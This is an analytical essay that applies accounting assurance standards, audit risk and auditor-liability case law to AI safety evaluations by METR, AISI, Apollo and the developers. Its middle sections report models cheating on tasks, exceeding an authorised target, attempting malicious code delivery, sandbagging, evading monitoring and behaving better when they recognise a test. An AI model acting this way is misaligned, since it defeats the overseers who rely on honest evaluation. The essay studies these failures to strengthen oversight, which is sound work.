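METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Investors also trust auditors whose working papers they never see, but auditors follow detailed common standards, and a regulator can inspect their files. No comparable body can inspect METR's files to check whether the evidence supports a doubling. METR has a good reputation, and it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague reviewed that person's work. But it also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives any evaluator a reason to complain less than it should.

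The reason for secrecy also doesn't justify withholding evidence from everyone. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic about the redactions in late November. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information, and accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to see the full report, and endorses the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

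A parliamentary committee publishes much of the evidence it receives, so Anthropic's caution there is understandable. The UK AI Security Institute would be a more suitable reader. It already handles sensitive information about models and doesn't compete with Anthropic, so showing it the withheld evidence should carry much less risk of accelerating a rival. It could then state publicly whether that evidence supports METR's conclusion, without revealing the details.

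## Limited and reasonable assurance, and proposed levels for AI audits

If a testing institute read the evidence that Anthropic withheld and announced that the evidence supported METR's conclusion, readers would still need to know how thorough the review was, because the institute could make the same announcement after an afternoon of reading or three months of testing. Accountants deal with this by offering two levels of assurance, limited and reasonable, which differ in the work they require and in how the conclusion is worded.

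The main international rules for assurance work other than financial audits and reviews are in the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). Accountants use the standard to check, for example, whether a company obeyed a law or whether its internal controls worked. They judge the company's claim against benchmarks, called criteria, and report to the people who must decide whether to trust it. The IAASB has since written a separate standard for sustainability reports, ISSA 5000, which has the same two levels, limited and reasonable assurance, according to acts.co.za's *IAASB Releases ISSA 5000 Extracts for Sustainability Assurance* (2025).

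### The work behind each level

Suppose a developer claims that its biological filters ran on every platform in March, and hires an accounting firm to check. The sample conclusions below follow the standard's wording.

| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of a wrong conclusion | Acceptable, but higher than for reasonable assurance | Acceptably low |
| Study of the client | Find where errors are likely and consider how the client prepared its claim | Assess the risks of error, examine the relevant controls and confirm that they are in place |
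| Typical evidence | Mainly questions to staff and broad comparisons, with fewer samples | More samples, tests of controls and evidence from outside the client |
| Sample conclusion | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the filters were off on any platform in March." | "In our opinion, the filters ran on every platform in March, in all material respects." |

For limited assurance, the firm might interview the head of security and look for odd drops in a chart of blocked requests. For reasonable assurance, it would probably make its own list of platforms and send each one a harmless prompt that should trigger the filter. With only the chart, the firm could easily have missed the problem on Anthropic's contractor platforms, because logging was off there too.

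If a firm giving limited assurance comes to believe that the claim may be materially wrong, it must keep investigating until it can dismiss or confirm the problem. A firm that starts a reasonable assurance engagement can't switch to limited assurance because it failed to find enough evidence.

Limited assurance ranges from barely useful to just short of reasonable assurance. The report must therefore summarise the work done and state that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. The IAASB adds that readers need more assurance when a wrong conclusion would hurt them more, and that sometimes only reasonable assurance is meaningful. Claims about catastrophic risk from AI seem an obvious case.

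### Suitable criteria and other preconditions

Before accepting a job at either level, an accountant must check that the parties have suitable roles and that people can identify and measure the subject consistently. The accountant must expect to get the necessary evidence and to put the conclusion in a written report. The job must also have a rational purpose, which is doubtful if, for example, the client mainly wants to attach the accountant's name to something inappropriate.

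The hardest precondition for AI is that suitable criteria must exist and that readers must have access to them. Suitable criteria have five properties:

- **Relevance:** they help readers make decisions.
- **Completeness:** they leave out nothing that could reasonably change those decisions.
- **Reliability:** different accountants who apply them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results.
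- **Neutrality:** they don't favour one answer.
- **Understandability:** readers can follow the result.

A rule that the filters must run on every platform is easily reliable in the IAASB's sense, provided that someone has defined "platform". Anthropic's threshold for the acceleration of AI research is not yet reliable in this sense, even though it is defined as a doubling of an earlier rate of progress. METR's estimates varied widely with the method of analysis, and the choice of baseline matters too, so two competent reviewers could examine the same company and disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

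Offering only limited assurance doesn't solve this problem. Criteria that are unsuitable for one level of assurance are also unsuitable for the other, because doing less testing doesn't remove the need to know what to test against. If the client can't fix a missing precondition, the accountant must not treat the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. If the law does require it, the accountant still can't state in the report that the work followed the standard.

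If suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of a subject, the accountant can still give assurance on that aspect and explain that the report doesn't cover the rest. The IAASB recognises that a client might exploit this, and suggests that an accountant asked to report on a company's successful environmental programmes should consider whether the company has larger programmes with worse results. A developer could similarly ask for assurance on its best-protected product and not mention the others.

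### The audit risk model

How much work an auditor needs to do depends partly on how well the client checks itself. The audit risk model describes this relationship with three risks, which the PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines roughly as follows:

- **Inherent risk** is the chance of a material error before the client applies any controls.
- **Control risk** is the chance that the client's controls fail to prevent the error or catch it in time.
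- **Detection risk** is the chance that the auditor's own procedures miss it.

The American standard only calls audit risk a function of these, but accountants often explain it by multiplying them. TSCPA's *Enhanced Auditor Guidance for Identifying and Assessing the Risk of Material Misstatement*, for example, describes the first two as a product. The full model is:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

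Suppose the inherent risk is 0.8, the client's controls miss half of the errors, and the auditor misses a tenth of those that remain:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.04

There is then a 4% chance that the accounts contain a material error and the auditor approves them anyway.

Now suppose the client has stopped checking carefully because it is counting on the auditor to find any errors. The auditor still rates control risk at 0.5, but the controls no longer catch anything and the true value is 1.0:

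0.8 × 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.08

Mutual reliance has doubled the risk to 8%, even though only one of the two sides has relaxed. The auditor has worked as carefully as before and still believes the risk is 4%. To bring it back down, the auditor would have to miss only 5% of errors instead of 10%, but has no obvious reason to try.

The client's lapse adds more risk under limited assurance. If a lighter review misses 30% of errors instead of 10%, the same lapse raises the risk from 12% to 24%.

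Auditing rules guard against this. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors can rely on a client's controls, and so rate control risk below the maximum, only if they have evidence from testing those controls. The tests would probably reveal that the client had stopped checking. The IAASB also reminds clients that an accountant's report does not replace their own processes.

Accountants giving limited assurance often don't test controls at all, so this safeguard is weakest where the auditor is already most likely to miss something. An AI evaluator with ten days at a developer is in a similar position, because it will rarely have time to find out whether the safety team checks its own results carefully. It is therefore prudent to assume that control risk is close to 1.0.

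The numbers in the model are less exact than they look. The IAASB treats assessing these risks as a matter of professional judgement, not precise measurement. The three risks can also affect each other. If a client stops checking, its errors may be crude and easy for an auditor to spot, or its records may be so poor that the auditor spots fewer. Nobody has a good figure for the inherent risk of a danger such as an AI model hiding its intentions.

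### Whether readers notice the difference

Two levels of assurance are useful only if readers can tell them apart. *Managing Expectations* (Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 117 MBA students, who stood in for ordinary investors, and 110 auditors with an average of 8.7 years' experience. Each participant read a fictional electronics company's statement about its water use and an assurance report at one of the two levels, then rated how confident they were that the statement was fair, accurate and complete.

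The students were less confident in the statement when it had only limited assurance (p = 0.003), but they were still more confident in it than the auditors were (p = 0.040). With reasonable assurance, the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.665). The students seem to have underestimated how much weaker limited assurance was.

The evidence for this gap is modest, since the p-value of 0.040 is only just below the usual cut-off of 0.05. The gap is also measured against the auditors' confidence, and the auditors may have been too cautious. On the other hand, participants had to identify the assurance level correctly before they could continue, and got feedback and another try if they were wrong. Real investors get no such help, so the experiment may well understate the gap.

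A smaller experiment in Egypt suggests how many readers might need that help. *Investors’ Reaction to Sustainability Disclosures Under Varying Assurance Levels and Assurer Types* (2026) collected 87 responses from business students who had first received an explanation of the assurance levels. It excluded participants who still got the level wrong, instead of correcting them, and this removed 39 responses, or 45%.

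The remaining 48 reacted more favourably to reasonable assurance, and their reactions did not differ significantly between audit firms and other kinds of firm. But every participant saw the limited report first, so the order could have caused some of the improvement.

These were business students reading about water use and renewable energy. Policymakers and customers reading about an AI model's hidden abilities would probably find the labels no easier to understand. An AI evaluator should therefore list the main things it did not do next to its conclusion, because readers won't learn enough from the word "limited".

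### Four levels for AI audits

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor has more access and time, examines more of the company, and relies less on its honesty.

| Level | What it covers | Duration | Access | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One AI system | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents and interviews | Obvious dangers and glaring gaps, but not deliberate concealment |
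| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems, and company practices more broadly | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, decision records, and staff across several departments | Negligence and cherry-picked results, but not sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | The whole company | Several years | All models in full, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large secret training runs, unless someone has compromised the monitoring |
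| AAL-4, very high | The whole company, including its hardware | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs, but not entirely new ways of evading checks |

At AAL-1, a typical conclusion would be "we found no evidence" of a certain ability in a three-week evaluation. At AAL-2, the auditor could report that it had reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. AAL-4 is meant for situations such as an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would take the other's word.

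Brundage and colleagues think all frontier AI should get at least an AAL-1 audit, and that the leading companies should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. They suggest the leading companies could include any that in the past year had produced a system within three months of the best available. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible in January, but thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

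Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million a year for the top two levels. These sums are small for companies that spend billions on computing, so a lack of skilled auditors and access is likely to limit audits more than cost does.

The names of the levels could mislead anyone who knows financial auditing. Reasonable assurance in a financial audit covers material misstatements, whether caused by fraud or by mistake. An AAL-2 audit assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor, so its "moderate" assurance is in this respect well below what shareholders get from an ordinary financial audit. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 reviews would not count as audits under some standards in other fields.

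The levels also combine how much an auditor examines with how sure the auditor is, which are separate under ISAE 3000. Under that standard, a firm can give reasonable assurance on one narrow claim and limited assurance on another in the same report. An AI evaluator might likewise be almost certain that the filters ran everywhere but know very little about the rest of the company, and a single AAL number would not show the difference.

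### The levels that the 2026 reviews reached

Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the highest level reached in practice when they wrote. They have not graded later reviews, so placing those reviews on the scale means inferring their level from the published terms.

METR's ten-day review of Claude Mythos 5.1 fits AAL-1, since it covered one model and relied mainly on what Anthropic provided. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic in the autumn came closer to AAL-2, and could fairly be described as applying AAL-2 methods to a small part of an AAL-2 scope. It took much longer and drew on internal data and staff interviews, but it answered one main question, and METR did not try the unreleased models or verify how the company made its release decisions.

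Apollo's four-month project at OpenAI could reach a similar level if its access was broad enough, but the two organisations disagree about whether it was. None of these reviews comes near AAL-3, because no evaluator had the authority to examine whatever it liked.

### Whether it is too early to audit

Cotra thinks much of the talk about auditing AI companies puts "the cart before the horse". She wrote in September 2026, after the security-test incidents prompted calls for outside groups to verify that developers were slowing down or following their safety policies. She considers this verification valuable, but doubts that anyone can yet do it properly when the risk in question is people losing control of AI.

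Her argument starts from the lack of settled measures. Developers publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. It is also hard to set an upper limit on the risk with confidence, even for the next few months, because AI might suddenly start improving itself much faster. No developer's public claims cover every important question, and the existing claims are too general to verify.

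Cotra wants outside investigators to behave more like scientists by forming hypotheses about the risk, finding creative ways to test them, and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Developers could then copy each other's safety methods, which they mostly learn about from public documents. Outside scientists, who have less to gain from rapid progress, could help set standards. Readers could also tell rigorous evaluators from friendly ones, which is hard when an evaluator publishes only a verdict.

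ISAE 3000 supports her position. In accounting terms, she is arguing that suitable criteria don't exist for loss-of-control risk, and under that standard the IAASB would not allow even limited assurance without them.

One reply is that an assurance level can be defined by process before the criteria mature. The AALs specify what an auditor can see, for how long, and which kinds of deception the audit could expose. None of this requires agreement on how likely a model is to escape human control. Without a theory of alignment, an auditor can already establish whether a developer ran the tests it described, reported all the results and followed its own release procedure, and whether test environments such as Irregular's could reach the internet.

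Assurance levels are also useful when Cotra's preferred remedy can't be fully applied. For example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about risk in its autumn assessment. When readers can't see the evidence, the next best thing is to tell them how thoroughly someone else examined it.

But if a test can't detect a dangerous model, an auditor who confirms that the developer ran it correctly has confirmed very little about safety, and a high assurance level would make the result look better than it is. Developers might also come to prefer claims that are easy to audit over claims that matter. And the evaluators who could check procedures are often the same people who could develop better measures, so time spent checking leaves them less time for that work.

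It makes sense to decide how to handle assurance separately for each claim. Developers could get reasonable assurance now on whether their filters run, whether their test environments are sealed and whether they followed their release procedures. Assurance on the claim that AI has not yet doubled the pace of research would first require an agreed baseline and method. For the claim that loss-of-control risk is very low, an evaluator should publish its evidence and judgement, as METR already tries to do, but should not attach an assurance level to the conclusion until there is something reliable to measure it against.

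## What it means when a safety test finds nothing

Much of the evidence that evaluators can publish about loss of control is that they looked for a problem and did not find it. An accountant giving limited assurance would write that "nothing has come to our attention", which doesn't tell readers how common the problem could still be. If the test consisted of many similar trials, evaluators can use statistics to estimate an upper limit on how often the problem occurs under those test conditions.

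### How many failures a clean result allows

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its uses, and an evaluator runs n independent trials that are representative of those uses. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. By convention, the evaluator looks for the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

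n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval that starts at zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the formula to surgeons whose patients had not yet suffered a particular complication, provided that there were more than 30 patients. They took it from a statistician named Hanley, whose 1983 paper had the title *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*

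With no failures in 300 trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. Over a million uses, that result is compatible with about 10,000 failures, or with none, since 1% is a limit and not an estimate. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million trials without a failure, so this method can't establish safety where a single failure would be a catastrophe.

A small test can find nothing even when the true success rate is much higher. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states in its introduction that the new models Sol and Terra were "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets" in testing. It later reports that Sol solved none of Irregular's nine "Elite" challenges and did not finish Doing Life, one of AISI's simulated networks, in ten attempts. The 3/n shortcut is too rough for samples this small, but the exact formula, 1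 − 0.05^(1/n), gives 95% upper limits on Sol's success rate of 28% for the Elite challenges and 26% for Doing Life.

Sol also came close, reaching step 21 of 23 on Doing Life in three of the ten attempts. An attacker can keep trying after ten attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would fail ten times in a row 60% of the time but would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts.

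### Trials unlike real use

A developer can make its trials more representative by taking them from real use. For the same system card, OpenAI had Sol rewrite the last reply in each of a set of past ChatGPT conversations, then graded the new replies automatically. It forecast that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. At that rate, a random sample of 300 replies would contain no violations 97% of the time, while a million replies would contain about 86.

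OpenAI checked the method by simulating an older model, GPT-5.5, and comparing the results with what GPT-5.5 had done. The typical error was small, a factor of 1.2. But the method can only cover the kinds of conversation that people already have, and OpenAI left out any that included images.

Evaluators have to invent scenarios to test for rarer dangers, and the results can depend heavily on the scenario. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reported that Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards and that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did.

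AISI got the opposite ranking from 100 simulated hacking challenges. Järviniemi and colleagues measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge. Astra did this in 32% of runs and Sol in 7%. Astra's result is hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tools were returning fabricated results, and it might behave better on the real internet. Even so, OpenAI's 0% does not show that Astra generally stays within its scope.

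### Weak attempts to draw out the behaviour

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can or will do. If evaluators give the model too little time or the wrong tools, they may miss the behaviour they are testing for.

In AISI's hacking challenges, Claude Opus 4.8 tried to deliver malicious code in 8% of runs, compared with 60% for Mythos 5. But in 153 of its 200 runs, Opus 4.8 reached the limit on how much text it could handle before it had used all its turns. It had already created a fake identity in 27% of runs, and Järviniemi and colleagues think it might have gone further in longer runs.

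A model's reason for holding back can matter more than the number of attempts. GPT-5.5 attempted no deliveries in 500 runs and Claude Opus 5.5 attempted none in 300, so the formula gives limits of 0.6% and 1%. GPT-5.5 looks slightly safer by this measure, but when it held back, its written reasoning mostly cited practical barriers, so it might well attack if those barriers were lower. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

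Both limits are also too low, because AISI ran the same 100 scenarios three times with Opus 5.5 and five times with GPT-5.5. If every repeat of a scenario gave the same result, each model would have had only 100 independent trials, and both limits would be 3%.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research gave Sol an incentive to answer questions wrongly and found that Sol's accuracy did not drop. OpenAI later found that Astra could underperform on tests without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. This finding makes a low score weaker evidence that the model lacks an ability, though it doesn't mean that Astra underperformed on purpose in ordinary tests.

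### A different version or setting

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. On 6 August, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a changed model under the same name, while Codex (its coding tool) and ChatGPT Work kept the earlier one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes the two by month and covers the new version separately. Someone who knows only the product's name could easily apply METR's result to the wrong model.

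A model's settings can matter as much as its version. OpenAI ran its safety tests of the August models at the lowest reasoning level available to users, because most use is at that level, and ran its capability tests at the highest. Both choices are sensible, but a clean safety result at the lowest level may not apply to users who select the highest.

Developers also carry findings over from one model to another. OpenAI (2026) generally treats the safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model using more computing power, and retests where it thinks the difference could matter. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic noted that it had already rated a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, as posing very low alignment risk. The 3/n limit applies only to the model and settings tested. Retesting everything after each small change would be wasteful,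 but a developer that extends the limit to other models or settings is making a judgement and should say so.

### Models that recognise a test

The main reason to doubt the clean result for Opus 5.5 is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's runs, while Anthropic's newer models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models attacked less because they were better aligned or because they were better at recognising the test.

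More realistic tests help only partly. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, imitated Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code to test whether four models would sabotage safety research, and confirmed no cases. On ordinary coding tasks, the models could barely distinguish the imitation from real use by AISI staff, and the best was right only 62% of the time. The models spotted the sabotage scenarios much more easily, because a request to change another AI's values is suspicious however realistic the software looks.

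One of the four models, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases when it could reason first, compared with 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but Souly and colleagues could not read GPT-5's reasoning, so they may have missed mentions there.

Even when reviewers can read a model's reasoning, a low rate of mentioning tests is ambiguous. OpenAI reports that Apollo saw Sol mention an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. It says Apollo warned that Sol might be less aware of tests or might just show its awareness less.

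Researchers disagree about how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link this awareness to more refusals and inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), however, cites a study that found only a limited effect when models mentioned a test.

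Reviewers who check whether a model can tell it is being tested may be measuring different things. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes eight experiments on 37 open models, in which only one of 15 correlations between different measures of awareness was significant. An evaluator who reports that a model seemed unaware should therefore state how they measured awareness.

Sometimes an evaluator that finds nothing should draw no conclusion. gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* reports that Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments. Saying so is close to an auditor's disclaimer of opinion, and is more useful to readers than reporting "no misalignment found".

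### Why a second clean result may add little

Two clean results are much better than one only if the second test could catch problems that the first one missed.

Out of 1,000 models, 100 have a dangerous tendency. A developer builds a test environment, and 20 of the dangerous models recognise it and always behave well in it. The test misses 10% of the other 80 by chance, which is another eight. It never raises a false alarm. A dangerous model therefore has a 28% chance of passing, and Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model is dangerous once it has passed:

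(0.1 × 0.28) / (0.1 × 0.28 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.030

So one clean result reduces the probability from 10% to 3%, which is well worth having. Now a second evaluator tests the models that passed. The outcome depends on the environment it uses:

| Tests passed | Dangerous models that pass, out of 100 | Chance that a model that passed is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 100 | 10% |
| One test | 28 | 3.0% |
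| Two tests in the same developer-built environment | 20.8 | 2.3% |
| Two independent tests in separate environments | 7.8 | 0.9% |

In the developer's environment, the second evaluator catches nearly all of the eight models that passed by chance, but the 20 that recognise the environment pass again. Even with more evaluators, further tests there could not bring the probability below about 2.2%. This is a milder version of the earlier case in which three reviewers all missed the same faults.

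The last row assumes that the second environment is as good as the first and that a model that recognises one is no more likely to recognise the other. In practice, a model that is good at spotting one test is probably good at spotting others, so two separately built tests would usually fall between the last two rows.

Even a government institute may share tools with a developer. AISI built both of its studies on Petri, an open-source testing tool from Anthropic that uses one AI model to simulate the environment for another. In the November study, Claude Opus 5 ran the simulations, graded the results and was also one of the models tested. If Opus 5 tends to miss some kind of bad behaviour, AISI's results for several models could all look too good.

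AISI had good reasons to start from an existing tool, Petri, and improved it. In the earlier study, Sonnet 4.5 judged AISI's version to look less like a test than the original 74% of the time, and people reviewed a sample of the transcripts that the automated grader had flagged. But when AISI and Anthropic both report a clean result from Petri, the second result is less than a full confirmation of the first.

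### How METR's finding on GPT-5.6 Sol changed as it travelled

After evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR did not believe that the model would enable fully automated AI research. METR reached that conclusion from its tests in an unusual way.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. Sol cheated on the tasks more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed an answer. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

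METR (2026) did not consider any of these numbers robust. It based its conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

OpenAI published its own summary of the evaluation two weeks later, with a link to METR's full text. The table compares the two.

| METR's post | OpenAI's summary in the system card |
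|---|---|
| Gives three estimates with very different values | Leaves out the estimates |
| Considers none of them robust | Keeps this caveat |
| Rests the conclusion on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend | Cites evaluation results and incident reports shared by OpenAI, but not the trend |
| Focused on capabilities, not alignment | Leaves this out |
| Warns that fewer visible signs of misbehaviour in future models could mean they have learned to evade detection | Leaves this out |
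| Notes that OpenAI had to approve the post, and that readers should not treat it as robust formal oversight | Leaves this out |

OpenAI also added its own explanation, that the cheating may reflect better instruction following and training for persistence. This may be true, but it makes the behaviour sound more benign than METR did. OpenAI changed METR's "do not believe" to the slightly firmer judgement that the model "would not" enable automated research.

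METR understood that OpenAI's approval process would check only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

METR also wrote that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, the higher of two levels. OpenAI makes the stronger claim that Sol doesn't reach the lower level, High. A reader who saw METR's name in that part of the card might think METR had confirmed both claims.

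Journalists mostly wrote about the cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* quotes METR's caveat about the numbers in full, and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* clearly explains why the numbers differ. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* also includes the caveat, but describes the cheating rate as the highest ever recorded among publicly tested models. METR had compared Sol only with public models it had evaluated itself, using one setup. R&D World reported that METR "could not produce a number", but METR produced three numbers and didn't trust any of them.

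The largest change came from Callahan (2026), who wrote in *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway* that METR, Apollo and AISI had all found evidence of the model actively concealing its behaviour during safety evaluations. This claim has some basis, since METR noted that Sol sometimes concealed misbehaviour and AISI saw it take steps to avoid checks it expected. But METR had mainly tested capabilities. According to OpenAI's summary, Apollo found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the earlier models it tested, and Sol completely misunderstood the purpose of one test about 70% of the time.

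OpenAI's changes made the finding more reassuring, and Callahan's made it more alarming. An evaluator can reduce both problems by writing a short statement of the result and its limits, and asking the developer to print it unedited.

### Wording for a negative finding

Such a statement should tell readers what the evaluator tried, what the result excludes and when it expires. AISI's result for Opus 5.5 could read:

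> We ran Claude Opus 5.5 on 100 simulated hacking challenges, three times each, with its cyber filters off. It never tried to deliver malicious code to anyone outside the challenge. For challenges like these, we can exclude a rate of such attempts above about 1% with 95% confidence if the runs were independent, or above about 3% if repeated runs of a challenge always give the same result. We can't exclude a higher rate in real work, because the model may behave better when a task looks like a test. This finding covers only the version we tested. It expires after six months, or sooner if the developer changes the model, gives it new tools or learns that the model has attacked an outsider.

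The six-month period follows METR's evaluation of an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR limited its forecast to six months and made it conditional on no break in the trend. The other triggers are necessary because a model can change much sooner, as Sol did within 41 days. For misalignment, METR considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than assessments of one model at its public release. Each periodic assessment could renew or withdraw expired findings.

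A capability result needs different wording, because a model that succeeds once has the ability. The evaluator should state the task, the number of attempts and how far the model got. For Sol, "did not finish Doing Life in ten attempts, but reached step 21 of 23 in three of them" would give a network's defenders much more information than "unable to".

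## Reliance disclaimers and the liability of reviewers

An auditor's reliance disclaimer states who may rely on a report and for what purpose. It differs from a disclaimer of opinion because an auditor can reach a firm conclusion and still warn a lender not to rely on it. Auditors include these warnings largely because of a series of lawsuits over who can claim money from an auditor after a careless audit.

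### Two cases that limited auditors' liability

In February 1924, the accounting firm Touche, Niven & Co. certified a balance sheet showing that Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, was worth about $1.07 million. The company was insolvent. A Stern employee had added $706,843 of invented sales to the ledger just after a junior accountant finished updating it. The accountant included the figure, intending to check it later, but apparently nobody checked it.

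The auditors gave Stern 32 numbered copies of the balance sheet. They knew he would show it to lenders, but they didn't know which ones. One copy went to Ultramares, a finance company that had refused to lend without a certified balance sheet. Stern's company went bankrupt the following January, and a jury awarded Ultramares $187,576.

Writing for New York's highest court in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, Cardozo (1931) threw out the award. He accepted that the evidence supported a finding of negligence, but held that the auditors owed a duty of care only to their client. Otherwise, he reasoned, a single slip could make them liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He contrasted them with public weighers who had issued a wrong certificate for a load of beans. The weighers were liable to the buyer, even though the seller had ordered the certificate,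 because they knew that this particular buyer would pay according to it.

The auditors still faced a claim for fraud. They had certified as fact, not only as opinion, that the balance sheet agreed with the company's books. A jury might conclude that they had never checked, and Cardozo considered it fraud to claim knowledge one doesn't have. He ordered a new trial on that claim because auditors owe honesty to everyone the client shows the certificate to.

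The leading British case, *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (House of Lords, 1990), arose from a takeover. Fidelity, a maker of electrical equipment, announced disappointing profits in May 1984. Its share price fell from 143p in March to 63p by early June. Caparo began buying shares, bought more after Fidelity sent out its audited accounts, and took over the company that autumn. It then sued the auditors, Touche Ross, for negligence, alleging that a reported profit of about £1.3 million should have been a loss of more than £400,000.

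The House of Lords had to decide only whether the auditors would have owed Caparo a duty of care if its allegations were true. It held that the auditors would not, even though Caparo already owned some of the shares. The law requires an audit to help shareholders exercise their rights together at the general meeting, not to help anyone decide whether to invest. Auditors are liable for this kind of financial loss only if they gave their statement to a known recipient for a specific purpose they knew about, and the recipient lost money by relying on it.

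Under the British test, liability depends heavily on what the auditor knows. An auditor who knows that a particular bank will use the accounts to decide on a particular loan is more likely to be liable than Touche Ross was.

### The Bannerman case and the standard disclaimer

The Royal Bank of Scotland was the main lender to APC, a company that hired out construction equipment, and its loan terms required APC to send it audited accounts. APC's auditors, Bannerman Johnstone Maclay, gave clean opinions on two sets of accounts. The bank said it had relied on them when it lent more money and bought a stake in the company. APC went into receivership in 1998, and the bank alleged that the auditors had negligently missed a fraud.

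The bank had never told the auditors that it was relying on them, but they knew who financed APC and would presumably have read its loan terms when checking whether it could stay in business. In July 2002, Lord Macfadyen, a Scottish judge, refused to dismiss the claim. According to Mondaq's *Accountants´ Liability Briefing* (2002), he ruled that auditors can owe a bank a duty of care if they know its identity and purpose and know that it is likely to rely on the accounts, even if they never intended it to. The auditors objected that they had to issue their report regardless of who would use it. He replied that they could have sent the bank a disclaimer, and that their silence could count as accepting responsibility.

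In response, the accounting firm PwC changed its standard audit report, and ICAEW's *The Audit Report and Auditors’ Duty of Care to Third Parties* (2003) recommended a paragraph for other firms to use. In the current version, the auditor states that the report is only for the company's shareholders as a body and that "we do not accept or assume responsibility to anyone other than the company" and those shareholders.

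A court first ruled on such a disclaimer paragraph in 2015. Barclays had helped finance the Von Essen hotel group under a £250 million loan facility, and said it had kept the loan going because of two audit reports by Grant Thornton, both of which contained the disclaimer. It alleged that the auditors had negligently missed fraudulent overstatements of the group's finances. Brick Court Chambers' *Grant Thornton granted summary judgment on auditors’ negligence claim* (2015), a summary from the barristers' chambers that represented the auditors, reports that the judge dismissed the claim without a trial. He found the wording clear, and thought it reasonable between two sophisticated businesses that both knew auditors normally limit their responsibility in this way.

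According to *Effect of disclaimer clause in audit report*, by the law firm CMS, the judge thought Grant Thornton could have owed Barclays a duty of care but for the disclaimer. CMS adds that consumers and small businesses might find it easier to argue that such a clause is unreasonable.

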